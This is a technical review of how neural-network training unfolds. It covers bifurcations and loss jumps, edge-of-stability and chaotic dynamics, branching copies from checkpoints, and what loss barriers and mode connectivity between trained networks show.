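Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, credit Kenji Doya with pointing out in 1992 that such bifurcations can disrupt training. They also cite a later study that found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance. They study networks in which each neuron passes on its activity if it is positive and zero otherwise. With M neurons there are 2^M combinations of "on" and "off", and the network is linear within each combination, so its fixed point there can be found by solving a linear equation.

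Their search method, SCYFI, assumes a combination of signs for the neurons, solves for the fixed point and checks whether the solution has those signs. If it doesn't, the method switches the signs that were wrong and tries again. To find cycles, it assumes a combination for every step. Checking every possibility for a cycle of length k would take about 2^(Mk) attempts. SCYFI needs far fewer in practice, but a finite search can miss some cycles. Repeating the search at successive training updates shows when a fixed point or cycle appears, disappears or changes stability.

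Eisenmann and colleagues prove that some of these bifurcations make the gradient explode. A one-neuron network shows why. While its activity is positive, it follows h(t+1) = s·h(t) + 0.1, where s is a weight, and its fixed point is 0.1/(1 − s). The fixed point is 1 at s = 0.9, 10 at s = 0.99 and 100 at s = 0.999. Over the same range, the fixed point's sensitivity to s rises from 10 to 100,000. Once s passes 1, the activity grows without limit. At other bifurcations, a stable state changes character when it meets the boundary at which a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient can vanish.

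In a small example, Eisenmann and colleagues trained two weights of a network to reproduce a 16-step cycle. The steep edges of the loss landscape coincided with the bifurcation curves that SCYFI found, and the loss jumped when a run crossed one. They then trained a 272-parameter network on recordings from a rodent neuron. It was already reproducing the neuron's spikes well when a bifurcation of the exploding kind sent its activity towards minus infinity, and the loss shot up. The network had lost learned behaviour rather than found a new solution.

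Generalized teacher forcing, a different training method, can avoid such jumps. It mixes the network's own activity with activity inferred from the data, giving the inferred activity a weight α. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that a large enough α rules out the exploding bifurcation. If the norms of the network's two weight matrices add up to r > 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 is sufficient. For r = 1.25, that means any α between 0.2 and 1. In an example with ten neurons, ordinary training produced several sharp jumps, while training with α = 0.1 gave a smooth curve and a much lower loss, so the jumps were not necessary for reaching a good solution. However, the comparison shows only one run of each method and does not test whether copies of a run would have ended differently.

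### Why learning narrows to one direction

Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, examine what gradient descent does near a bifurcation of a recurrent network. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each neuron's activity, at every time step and for every example. A small training update then changes the activity by

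δh = −η JJᵀ∇ₕL,

where ∇ₕL is the change in activity that would raise the loss fastest. The matrix JJᵀ is the learning kernel, which Hazelden and Shea-Brown call the global empirical neural tangent kernel. If one of its eigenvalues is much larger than the rest, almost any error changes the activity in the same direction.

This happens near a bifurcation because small disturbances take a long time to die out. Let x be the distance from a fixed point, with x(t+1) = (1 + μ)x(t). The effect of a small change in μ on x(t) is proportional to

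t(1 + μ)^(t−1)·x(0).

After 100 steps, the sensitivity of the state to μ is 100·x(0) at the critical value μ = 0, but only about 0.003·x(0) at μ = −0.1. Weight changes that alter μ can therefore have a larger effect than all others. Hazelden and Shea-Brown prove that the kernel then reduces to a single direction if the network's other sensitivities stay bounded and its activity stays near the fixed point.

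They tested this in networks of 32 neurons, each built to contain a known bifurcation. Near saddle-node, transcritical, pitchfork and period-doubling bifurcations, the kernel had an effective rank between 1.00 and 1.07, where 1 means that a single direction accounts for the whole kernel. At a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, where the activity starts to circle around a fixed point, the effective rank was 2.08. This agrees with the theory, because circling needs two dimensions.

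The student–teacher example shows the effect during training, as a student network learned to reproduce the output of a teacher network from the same starting activities. The student's loss dropped sharply near a pitchfork bifurcation, and the effective rank of the kernel fell towards one at the same point. The pitchfork creates two stable states, but a single set of weights contains both, so training has not selected one of two solutions.

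The narrowing can also make part of a task worse. In another experiment, a network had to settle at one of two fixed points from some starting activities and follow a cycle from others. Around update 8,800, the loss on the fixed points dropped abruptly while the loss on the cycle rose. The network eventually learned both, so it had enough capacity. Near a bifurcation, the errors from both subtasks act through the same direction, which can help one subtask and harm the other.

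Hazelden and Shea-Brown note that other slow changes in a network's activity can lower the effective rank, so a fall in rank does not prove that a bifurcation has occurred. Effective rank also does not measure commitment, because it describes the next update, not where copies of the run would end.

### The stability limit of gradient descent

Bifurcations of the training process do not require a recurrent network. Near a minimum, the loss along one direction is approximately L(x) = λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λx, so gradient descent gives

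x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)x(t).

The distance from the minimum shrinks only if |1 − ηλ| is less than 1, which means that ηλ must lie between 0 and 2. With λ = 10 and a starting distance of 1:

| Learning rate η | ηλ | Factor per step | Distance after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.19 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | −1.1 | 2.6 |

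When the factor is negative, each step overshoots the minimum. In a network with many weights, the direction with the greatest curvature reaches the limit first. This greatest curvature is called the sharpness.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch gradient descent, the sharpness tends to rise to about this limit of 2/η and then hover there, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls in the long run. This is called the edge of stability. In a small transformer, Farid measured several curvatures 5% to 14% above 2/η without the run diverging. The curvature along the actual step was equal to 2/η. Farid therefore calls a sudden spike in the loss a bifurcation only if some parameter can be shown to cross a stability threshold.

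### Period doubling

A run can avoid diverging above the limit because real losses are not exactly quadratic. For example, the curvature of the loss log cosh(p) is greatest at its minimum, p = 0, and falls off on both sides. If the learning rate times the curvature at the minimum is 2.22, a run moves away from zero until it alternates between p = 0.584 and p = −0.584. This change, in which a fixed point loses stability and a cycle of two points replaces it, is called a period-doubling bifurcation.

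A single run alternates between the two points, and the loss slopes down towards zero at both, so neither is a minimum or a separate solution. Halving the learning rate at either point makes the next step land exactly on zero, and the loss falls from 0.16 to 0. A scheduled cut in the learning rate can therefore cause a sudden drop in loss even when only one outcome is possible. If two copies alternated out of phase and an experimenter stopped both at the same step, their weights would look like two clusters, but the loss is lower halfway between them.

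The double-well loss (u² − 1)²/4 does have two solutions, and training on it can involve both period doubling and a choice between solutions. The curvature at both minima is 2, so the stability limit is η = 1. At η = 1.1, a run in the right-hand well alternates between 0.815 and 1.116, and a run in the left-hand well between −0.815 and −1.116. The two cycles contain four points in total, but the loss still has only two solutions.

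Song and Yun (2023), in *Trajectory Alignment*, show how a run can leave such a cycle without a change in the learning rate η. One of their models has two weights, x and y, and the loss log cosh(xy). At a minimum with x = 0, the curvature is y². If y² is greater than 2/η, x oscillates around zero. Each oscillation also pulls y towards zero, because the gradient with respect to y is x·tanh(xy), which always has the same sign as y. The curvature therefore falls slowly until it reaches 2/η, and then the oscillation dies away. Here y is a slowly changing control parameter, and the run goes through the period doubling in reverse, from a two-point cycle to a fixed point.

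Runs from different starting weights followed the same curve and ended near the same point, so this bifurcation brought them together. Song and Yun prove this for two simple kinds of network trained on a single example. They also trained larger tanh networks on one example and tracked two quantities for each run, its error and a measure of its sharpness relative to the limit. The runs' paths in these two quantities aligned more closely in wider networks. But two runs can match in both quantities and still have different weights, so this alignment does not show that they reached the same solution.

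Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, extends the proofs to more loss functions. The condition for a loss l at its minimum is

3(l‴)² − l⁗l″ > 0,

where the primes count derivatives. If it holds and the learning rate is slightly above the limit, the even-numbered steps of a nearby run converge to one point and the odd-numbered steps to another, on opposite sides of the same minimum. When the loss depends on a product of two weights, l(xy), Gan proves that a run starting slightly above the limit converges to a minimum if the learning rate is small enough. If it starts far enough above the limit, its final sharpness is just under 2/η. For log cosh and η = 0.08, the formula gives 24.88, compared with a limit of 25.

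Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meets the condition. Plain squared error does not meet it by itself, but does in a chain of four or more layers with one weight each, if half of the weights share one value and the other half share another. The theorem does not cover ordinary networks with many separate weights. Gan trained such a network, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons, on 5,000 images. A many-dimensional version of the condition held while the sharpness oscillated around 2/η, which is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it.

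### Chaotic training at intermediate learning rates

In May 2026, news outlets reported that neural networks learn faster at the edge of chaos (e.g. Infobae, *Llevar a la IA al borde del caos puede ayudarla a aprender*, 2026). The reports were based on *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025), which uses the double-well loss to show how chaos can arise. As the learning rate increases, cycles of two points are replaced by longer cycles and then by motion that never repeats. Above η ≈ 1.6, an overshoot can carry a run across the hump into the other well.

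For the main experiment, Jiménez-González and colleagues trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They used all 60,000 training images at every step, so there was no SGD noise. For each of 50 sets of starting weights, they also trained five copies with those weights changed by at most one part in 100 million. At a learning rate of 10, the distance between copies nearly doubled every epoch for about 30 epochs and then levelled off. Training was fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where almost every set of starting weights began to show this exponential divergence. At a learning rate of 20, the network failed to learn. The pattern also appeared with other datasets and types of network.

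The paper measures how far apart the diverging runs' weights moved and how long the networks took to reach 90% test accuracy. It does not establish whether the runs reached different solutions, because weights can be far apart even if the networks share a basin or classify new images in the same way.

In *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) summarised each network's position by a single number, calculated from the distances between its weights at different times, and averaged it over the last 50 steps. At each learning rate, they compared 26 runs with almost identical starting weights. The endpoints stayed close together below a learning rate of about 7.5 and spread widely above it.

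They interpret the spread as evidence that the runs reached different minima. That is plausible, but they did not measure the loss between the endpoints or compare the networks' predictions on individual images. As they point out, accuracy curves cannot show whether the minima are different. Runs in different minima can have almost identical curves, and runs in the same basin can have different curves because one is learning faster.

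## Training copies apart from a shared checkpoint

Researchers copy a network at several checkpoints, finish training the copies separately, and compare the results to see how late in training the outcome can still change.

### The branching procedure

A branching experiment has five steps:

1. Train a network for k steps and save a checkpoint with its weights, the optimizer's state and its place in the learning-rate schedule.
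2. Make two or more copies of the checkpoint.
3. Disturb the copies. Either give each copy its own batch order and image augmentation from then on, or change one copy's weights once and give all copies the same batches.
4. Train every copy to the end and compare the results.
5. Repeat from other checkpoints and other seeds.

Fresh noise for each copy shows how much the outcome can still vary in ordinary training. A single change to the weights shows how strongly training amplifies a disturbance of known size, but only if nothing else differs between the copies. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding errors are also a small disturbance. Before measuring anything, *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) ran an undisturbed copy twice from each of three checkpoints (early, middle and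 late) and required the weights, optimizer state and outputs to match bit for bit. It also made sure that no copy shared computer memory with its checkpoint, since training one copy might then have altered the starting point of the next.

The fraction of copies that end in solution A is an estimate of p(k), the probability of ending there. If 11 of 20 copies made at step 1,000 reach A, the estimate is 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.77. If 19 of 20 copies made at step 3,000 reach A, the estimate is 0.95, with an interval of about 0.75 to 1.00. These invented results would be good evidence that p(k) had risen, since a difference this large would appear less than 1% of the time if p(k) were the same at both steps. They would not show that the run had committed, because p(k) could still be 0.8 at step 3,000. Raising the lower end of the interval to 0.95 would require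 72 copies, all ending in A.

Most studies train only two or three copies per checkpoint and test whether pairs end in the same solution. If there are two possible solutions and each copy reaches the first with probability p, a pair matches with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 when p = 0.5 and 0.82 when p = 0.9. One matching pair is therefore weak evidence of commitment. It is much stronger evidence when there are thousands of possible solutions, because copies of an uncommitted run would then almost never match.

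### The loss barrier

To decide whether two finished networks share a basin, researchers usually move along the straight line between their weights and record the loss on the way. For networks with weights θ₁ and θ₂, the loss barrier is

B = max over 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ].

At α = 1/2, every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. The subtracted terms give the loss we would see if it changed linearly between the two networks. In the double-well loss (u² − 1)²/4, the barrier between the two minima is 1/4, the height of the hump. If B is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity, and the studies below count them as sharing a basin. Networks separated by a barrier do not always behave differently.

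Some studies subtract the plain average of the two end losses instead. The two versions agree when the ends have equal loss. If the end losses are 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss changes linearly between them, the formula above gives zero, but subtracting the average gives 0.1. Studies also differ in whether they measure loss or the percentage of misclassified examples, and in how many points they test along the line.

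### The first branching studies

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced this use of the barrier in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained copies of image classifiers with different SGD noise and measured the rise in classification error at 30 points along the line between the copies. They called a network stable if the rise averaged less than 2 percentage points over nine comparisons, three for each of three sets of starting weights.

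| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photos, 10 classes) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (photos, 1,000 classes) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

When Frankle and colleagues copied the four larger networks at the start of training, the average error on the straight line between the trained copies rose to the level of random guessing, so nearly every pair must have had a barrier. If the networks could reach only two basins, at least half of the pairs should have ended in the same one by chance. These networks could therefore reach many basins, at least as the straight-line test defines them.

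The barriers shrank as k increased. Later copies had less time to drift apart, and copies made at the last step were necessarily identical. To test whether this explained the trend, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full number of steps, however late they had made it, and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment. Even returning to the high initial learning rate did not send the copies into different basins. The control did not include the ImageNet networks. For those networks, the step at which copies became stable also depended on whether the barriers were measured on training or test images. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than on test images, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any checkpoint they tried.

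Frankle and colleagues had a practical reason to find out when a network becomes stable to SGD noise. They removed most of a trained network's weights, reset the rest to their values at step k, and trained the smaller network again. The sparsest of these networks regained full accuracy only when they were stable. The pruned ResNet-20 lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy when they reset it to its starting weights, but matched the full network when they reset it to weights from a later step, at which it was stable.

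The 2,000 steps for ResNet-20 are about five epochs. This roughly agrees with Fort and colleagues, who used the same method later that year and reported two or three epochs, and elsewhere a range of two to five. The barrier still vanished within a few epochs when they held the learning rate constant, which suggests that late copies can stay together without cuts in the learning rate late in training.

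They also measured how often two copies gave different answers on test images, scaled so that 1 means the copies' errors were unrelated. Copies that split later in training finished closer together by this measure, and the distance kept shrinking with later splits even after the barrier had disappeared.

### One disturbance and no other noise

Fresh SGD noise keeps disturbing the copies until training ends, so the experimenter cannot tell which steps mattered or how large a disturbance has to be to make them diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this noise by giving both copies the same batches with the same augmentation. Without a disturbance, the copies came out identical. The only difference they introduced was a single change to one copy's weights at a chosen step.

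Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights in two ways. A batch perturbation moves the weights along the gradient of one newly drawn batch, much like an extra training step. A Gaussian perturbation moves them in a random direction. A 1% perturbation is about 1% as large as all the network's initial weights taken together.

In their main experiment, Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. Perturbing its weights by 0.01% at the start produced a large barrier at the end. They then applied changes of this scale to fewer and fewer weights and found that changing a single weight was enough. That change is far smaller than the rounding differences between ordinary processors, so two runs with the same seed can end in different basins unless the experimenter also controls the hardware.

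The same small perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied after only 0.5% of training, or 125 steps. In a conference poster on *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues place the rapid drop in sensitivity within the first 2%. Either way, the drop happened while the learning rate was still rising to its full value. Sensitivity kept falling, and halfway through training only perturbations of about 10% still produced a barrier.

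As in the pitchfork model, the point at which a run commits depends on the size of the disturbance. Halfway through training, this network would return to the same basin after a 1% change but might not after a 10% change. The direction of the change matters too. At the start, random changes and changes along a gradient both produced large barriers, but later the networks withstood random changes better.

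Kwok and colleagues also tested a single batch perturbation scaled to the size of one noisy training step. For comparison, they repeated the experiment of Frankle and colleagues, in which fresh noise continues from the same step onwards. The single perturbation never produced higher barriers than the continuing noise, which confirms that one small change is the weaker test of commitment.

Kwok and colleagues tested whether the copies differed only in the order of their neurons. Lining up the neurons with a matching algorithm did not lower the barriers, but such algorithms can miss the best match, so this does not rule out reordering. The copies' internal activity also differed more when the barrier was higher, which reordering alone would not explain. Averaging the outputs of two copies improved test accuracy more when their activity was less alike, so the disturbance had produced useful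 differences.

A longer learning-rate warm-up and a shallower, wider network each made training more stable, but a barrier remained even with both changes when the perturbation came at the start. Training with Adam, an optimizer that scales the step for each weight separately, was less stable than training with SGD. The main text and the appendix report opposite effects for larger batches and for weight decay, so the study does not settle how either affects stability.

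### How the copies drift apart

A common model of chaos predicts that a small gap between two copies grows exponentially. If H is the matrix of curvatures and δ the difference between the copies' weights, gradient descent gives approximately

δ(t+1) = (I − ηH)δ(t),

where I is the identity matrix. Where the loss curves downwards, the gap grows by some factor at every step. At 1% per step, a perturbation of 0.01% would grow to the size of the initial weights after about 930 steps, and one ten times smaller would take about 230 steps longer.

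Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth over training in either the distance between the weights or the barrier, and the curves for perturbations of different sizes were almost indistinguishable. They do not settle on a mechanism. One possibility is a brief exponential phase that ends too early to be visible on the scale of a whole run. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in their language model, where making a weight perturbation a hundred times larger barely changed how far apart the copies were 200 steps later. They attribute this to saturation, meaning that the gap had already stopped growing. Exponential divergence does occur in some settings, such as the digit classifier from the previous section.

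In the image classifiers that Kwok and colleagues trained from scratch, copies whose weights were further apart had higher barriers between them. This relation was weak or absent in several language models that they fine-tuned, so distance is not a reliable substitute for measuring the barrier directly.

### Fine-tuning from a pretrained network

Kwok and colleagues also applied the method to fine-tuning, in which a network that has already learned one task trains on another. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. From a late pretraining checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% produced no measurable barrier, even at the very start of fine-tuning. The copies still moved apart, ending at a distance of 39.4 after a perturbation of 0.001% and 40.4 after one of 1%. When fine-tuning started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through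 pretraining, the barriers resembled those of a network training from scratch.

More pretraining did not always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that classifies text, from checkpoints after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The last checkpoint led to the highest barriers on two tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question and judging whether one text implies another. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, from checkpoints after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion word-pieces of pretraining. Again, later checkpoints tended to give higher barriers.

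An image transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet also had barriers about ten times higher than the version without it. This comparison is less controlled because the researchers did not know the learning-rate schedule of the extra training.

They suggest that the models had overfitted to their pretraining data, and point out that BERT's last checkpoint was less accurate on the two tasks before fine-tuning. But these tasks have two possible answers, and all three checkpoints scored between 44% and 54%, close to guessing. After fine-tuning, the last checkpoint was the most accurate on the question task, at 91%, compared with 89% and 84% for the earlier ones. Lower stability here meant that fine-tuning could lead to several basins even after a long shared history, not that the model was worse.

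### When a split becomes visible

Whether two copies appear to share a basin depends on when they are compared as well as when one is disturbed. Zhou and colleagues changed one copy's weights by about one part in 10 million at step t₀, trained both copies with identical SGD noise and compared them at many later steps t₁. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a substantial barrier appeared only if t₀ was no later than about step 2,500 and t₁ was later than that step. Copies that would end in different basins could therefore appear to share one for more than 2,000 steps. An experimenter who stopped training after a few hundred steps would have dated commitment too early. The share of test images on which the copies disagreed followed a similar pattern.

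The training path also changed direction most clearly at step 2,500. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that this turn marks the end of the chaotic phase. For ResNet-20, the turn came between steps 100 and 500. The learning kernel, which describes how training on one example affects the output on another, stopped changing rapidly at about the same time. These measurements agree, which supports the conjecture, but they come from two networks and one dataset.

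The VGG-16 result is surprising because Frankle and colleagues found the network stable to full SGD noise from step 1,000, yet Zhou and colleagues found that a minute change still had an effect at step 2,500. If one small disturbance has less effect than continuing noise, as Kwok and colleagues found, the network should become stable to the small change first. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that the studies used different criteria for stability. Frankle and colleagues allowed error to rise by 2 percentage points, while Zhou and colleagues looked at test loss, which can rise while nearly all classifications stay the same. Differences in the training recipe may also have contributed.

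Training still mattered after the transition. The kernel kept changing, but its distance from any earlier reference point soon levelled off, so Zhou and colleagues describe its path as confined to a narrow cone. They also switched networks to linearised training at different steps, and later switches generally gave better final test accuracy, especially after step 2,000.

### The optimiser and the time of splitting

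The level of SGD noise changes what lies between two copies. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, summarise this level as

S = η / (B(1 − μ)),

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and μ is the momentum, which sets how strongly past gradients influence each step. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect on S as halving the batch size.

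They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 at a constant learning rate for 2,000 epochs and saved a checkpoint every 20 epochs. From each checkpoint they trained two copies for 30 more epochs while lowering the learning rate, then averaged the copies' weights. At a learning rate of 0.2, the averaged network was typically 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a single copy. At 0.01 the gain was only 0.2 points, although single copies from both settings could reach about 75% accuracy. Across combinations of learning rate and batch size, the gain rose to a peak and then fell as S increased. When the learning rate was too high, averaging failed altogether.

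A small gain from averaging can therefore have opposite causes, so the gain does not directly measure commitment. Copies that train with little noise have very similar internal features, so averaging them adds little. Copies that train with too much noise may be incompatible.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues fixed the total length of training and varied the epoch of the split. After an early split, the loss formed a hill between the finished copies. With later splits, the hill flattened and then became a valley, where the networks in between had a lower loss than either copy. The barrier formula gives zero for both a flat loss and a valley, so an experimenter who records only the barrier would see the copies come to share a basin but miss the later change from flat to valley.

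### Gradual commitment in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much variety copies of a language model lose when they share part of their training. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, split them into copies at four points in training, and gave the copies the same remaining data in different orders. They measured disagreement as the reduction in loss from pooling the copies' predictions, a reduction that is zero if the copies agree completely.

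They compared this disagreement with that between models trained separately from the start. If the split comes at step b of T, the share of disagreement that the copies have lost is approximately

0.857·(b/T)^0.445.

At their four splitting points, the formula gives:

| Training before the split | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 62.5% | 70% |

A split halfway through training would lose about 63%. The curve describes a gradual narrowing over most of the run, with no specific moment of commitment. The formula fails at the very end, where it gives 86% even though the copies are identical and the loss must be 100%.

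A gradual curve could be the average of thousands of predictions that each became fixed suddenly, but at different times. An experimenter would have to follow individual predictions across many copies to tell whether each one settles suddenly or gradually. The figures are also hard to compare with those for image classifiers, which are for when the basin becomes fixed rather than when predictions do.

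Sensitivity may not fall steadily. In their language-model run, Liu and colleagues also scored each checkpoint by how strongly training would amplify a small disturbance. The score was highest at step 2,000 and lowest at step 4,000. To test the score, they trained disturbed and undisturbed copies for 200 steps and then compared their next updates. The updates differed by 96% of the size of an update when the copies started from step 2,000, and by 4% when they started from step 4,000. In two other seeds, the sensitive checkpoints they chose were at steps 1,500 and 3,500, so the step found in one run would not have applied to another.

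These comparisons cover only 200 steps, so they do not show where the copies would have ended up. The size of the difference between copies also depends on how it is measured. At one sensitive checkpoint, the disturbance changed 35.7% of the model's top predictions for the next word-piece after 200 steps. When the copies wrote longer passages, only 0.8% were identical, because one changed word alters everything that follows.

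## What a loss barrier between two networks shows

A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute exactly the same function, and networks with no barrier between them can still respond differently to new data. Branching studies nevertheless usually treat a barrier between two trained copies as a sign that they reached different solutions.

### Same function, high barrier

Consider a network with two hidden neurons,

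f(x) = v₁R(w₁x) + v₂R(w₂x),

where R(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1, one neuron responds to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs, so the network computes |x|. Swapping the neurons gives w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, and the network still computes |x|.

Suppose the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with a desired output of 1. On the straight line from the original weights to the swapped ones, the loss changes as follows:

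| Fraction of the way | w₁ | w₂ | Output at x = ±1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two networks compute the same function, and their weights differ only because some neurons have been swapped. Halfway along the line between their weights, the network's output doesn't depend on its input, and the loss barrier is 0.5. If we swap the neurons back before drawing the line, the two sets of weights are identical and there is no barrier.

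A layer of N neurons has N! possible orders. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements. So two networks that start from different random weights will almost never have matching neurons in the same positions. Copies of one checkpoint, however, begin with their neurons in the same order, and Kwok and colleagues could not lower the barriers between such copies by reordering the neurons.

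### Different functions, no barrier

Two models can rely on different cues even when there is no loss barrier between them, as a linear example shows. Let the model predict y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and suppose that both cues, x₁ and x₂, always equal y in the training data. The weights (1, 0) use only the first cue, and the weights (0, 1) use only the second. All weights on the line segment between them also predict y perfectly, so the training loss is zero along the whole segment. But on an input where the cues disagree, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

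In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this exception for linear models but consider such cases mostly theoretical in trained networks.

### Aligning neurons before measuring

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods for reordering one network's neurons to match another's. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. Weight matching pairs neurons with similar weights and needs no data. Finding the best weight match exactly is impractical in deep networks, so this method reorders one layer at a time until the match stops improving. The third method, which is the slowest, searches for the order that gives the lowest loss halfway between the two networks.

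These methods removed the barrier between independently trained networks that recognise handwritten digits, and between extra-wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they reduced it by 67%. Before alignment, the straight-line test would have placed all these pairs in separate basins.

Narrower networks kept a barrier, perhaps only because the methods failed to find a suitable reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed, without using SGD, a pair of networks that no reordering can connect. Connectivity after alignment therefore depends on the solutions that training tends to find as well as on the architecture. It also depends on how long the networks have trained, since the methods could not remove the barriers early in training.

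### Alignment in transformers

Reordering is not enough for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because their weights can change in other ways without affecting the output. For example, an attention head, which determines how much each word draws on the others, uses the product of its "query" and "key" weights. With one weight of each kind, 2 × 3 and 6 × 1 both give 6, but averaging the weights gives 4 × 2 = 8. The layers also read from and write to a shared vector, which we can rotate without changing the output if we make the matching rotation to all the weights that use it.

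In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) brought these symmetries into one framework. They used it to find the first straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained networks, both for image transformers and for GPT-2 language models.

In June 2026, Li and Shen, in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), extended the approach to public language models with up to 7 billion weights. Their method starts from weight matching and then gives both models adjustable rotations and other transformations that leave their outputs unchanged. At each step, it picks a random point on the line between the models, measures the loss there on a batch of text, and adjusts the transformations to lower it. These are the barriers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles,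 in nats:

| Pair of models | Before alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 8.10 | 1.53 |

Most of each barrier therefore came from mismatched weights that alignment could correct, even for the Hugging Face pair, which had trained on different text collections. The result depended heavily on the alignment method. Weight matching alone slightly raised the barrier between the 1-billion-weight Pythia models, to 4.75. Someone who tried only this method might have concluded that symmetry could not explain the barrier.

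However, the low figures make the paths look flatter than they are. The method trains its transformations on WikiText, so the models along the line partly adapt to that text. For the largest Pythia pair, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) is about 13 at both ends, below 10 a tenth of the way in from either end, and 15.7 in the middle. The loss in the middle is therefore 0.18 nats higher than at the ends, but 0.48 nats higher than at the two low points.

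The models on the line also lose abilities that WikiText does not measure. An original 1-billion-weight Pythia model answered 83.9% of the questions in a science test correctly, while the merged model answered 64.4%. For OLMo, it is unclear how much of the remaining barrier could be removed by better alignment and how much reflects a real difference between the models.

### Curved paths between solutions

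The barrier only tests the straight line. In 2018, two research groups found that curved paths of low loss often connect independently trained networks. Spare neurons make such paths possible. Suppose we add a third neuron to the network that computes |x|, with both of its weights at zero. We can now swap the first two neurons without raising the loss at any point:

1. Set w₃ to 1. The output doesn't change because v₃ is still 0.
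2. Raise v₃ to 1 while lowering v₁ to 0. The third neuron takes over from the first.
3. Change w₁ to −1, then let the first neuron take over from the second in the same way.
4. Change w₂ to 1, let the second neuron take over from the third, and return w₃ to 0.

The straight line between the same two networks still has a barrier of 0.5. With only two neurons, no path between the networks avoids a barrier, because w₁ would have to pass through zero while that neuron is still needed.

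If any path of low loss placed two networks in the same basin, nearly all sufficiently large trained networks might share one basin, whatever they had learned. For example, Lubana and colleagues trained some networks on CIFAR-10 photos with a small box whose position gave away the class, and others on photos without the box. The first group learned to rely on the box, and the second ignored it. Simple curves of low loss connected the two kinds of network, but straight lines did not, even after reordering the neurons.

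They conjecture that if a barrier remains after accounting for symmetries, the two networks must rely on different features of the input. They show this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. To test it in larger networks, they took networks that relied on a box in the photos and fine-tuned them on photos without boxes. At low learning rates, the fine-tuned networks usually had no barrier to their earlier versions and kept relying on the box. At high learning rates, a barrier appeared and the networks stopped relying on the box.

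Ordinary accuracy could hide this reliance. After fine-tuning on 2,500 photos without boxes, one set of networks classified 70% of such photos correctly. When the box appeared in a random position, accuracy fell to 16%. When the box was in the right position but the photo behind it was wrong, the networks gave the answer the box indicated 91% of the time.

Lubana and colleagues then added one training term that forced a barrier to form and another that discouraged the network from using the box. The resulting networks scored about 70% wherever the box was, and no better than chance when only the box was informative. Both terms were necessary, so the experiment does not show that forcing a barrier is enough to change what a network relies on.

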